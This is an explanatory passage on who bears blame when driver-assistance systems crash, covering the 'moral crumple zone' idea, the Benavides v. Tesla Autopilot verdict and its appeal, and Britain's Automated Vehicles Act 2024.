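Story accepts that drivers cannot always intervene in time, and that designers may deserve more blame because they have longer to think. The argument is therefore firmest on a narrower claim, that a driver is to blame if the crash would not have happened without their negligence, even if others share the blame. Story adds that a blameless driver should still feel a different regret from a bystander's, because they chose to use the car.

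The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to warn of the opposite mistake. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame even when they had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and its makers.

The two views agree about many cases. A driver who goes to sleep on purpose is negligent on Story's account, and calling them a crumple zone would not excuse them. Blaming an alert driver with half a second to react would be what Elish warns against, since that driver is not negligent. The hard cases are those in between, such as a driver whose attention drifts after two uneventful hours. Carmakers can predict from decades of vigilance research that many drivers will do this. The lapse may still be the driver's fault,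 but because it is predictable, the carmaker has a duty to design for it. Both can therefore be to blame, and a court may have to decide in what proportions.

### Benavides v. Tesla

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami reached a verdict in a case about a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on and bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. According to Insurance Journal (2026), the car went through a junction at about 62 mph. It hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

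The jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Electrek. It ordered the company to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it.

Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, argues that the law should not require carmakers to adopt non-standard features. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the award or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If compensation is taken as $43 million, that limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about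 $129 million.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the jury found the driver primarily responsible and that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The second point matters more because punitive damages concern Tesla's own conduct, so the driver's larger share of the blame doesn't settle whether the company deserved them.

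Part of that conduct was how Tesla described Autopilot. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 Tesla video, later revealed to be staged, which said the person in the driving seat was "only there for legal reasons". Saying this weakens a company's argument that drivers knew they had to supervise. It also makes the tracing condition harder to meet, because the driver needs an accurate idea of their role.

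The verdict does not set a general rule that carmakers owe a third of the damages when a supervised system fails. Another jury could divide responsibility differently, and the appeal could change the result.

### A law that moves liability from the driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, by contrast, the person in the driving seat of a car the government has authorised as self-driving becomes a "user-in-charge" while the automation is on. Prosecutors generally cannot charge that person over how the car drives, for example if it runs a red light. Instead, the company behind the system answers to the regulator for its behaviour. The user-in-charge keeps other duties, such as insuring the car, and must take over if the car issues a request with enough warning. The government has been aiming to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

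The Act gives immunity only to people in cars that can drive safely without anyone watching the road. A Level 2 driver gets none, however capable or reliable the automation is. A carmaker whose system could almost drive unsupervised would therefore have a legal reason to keep asking the driver to watch.
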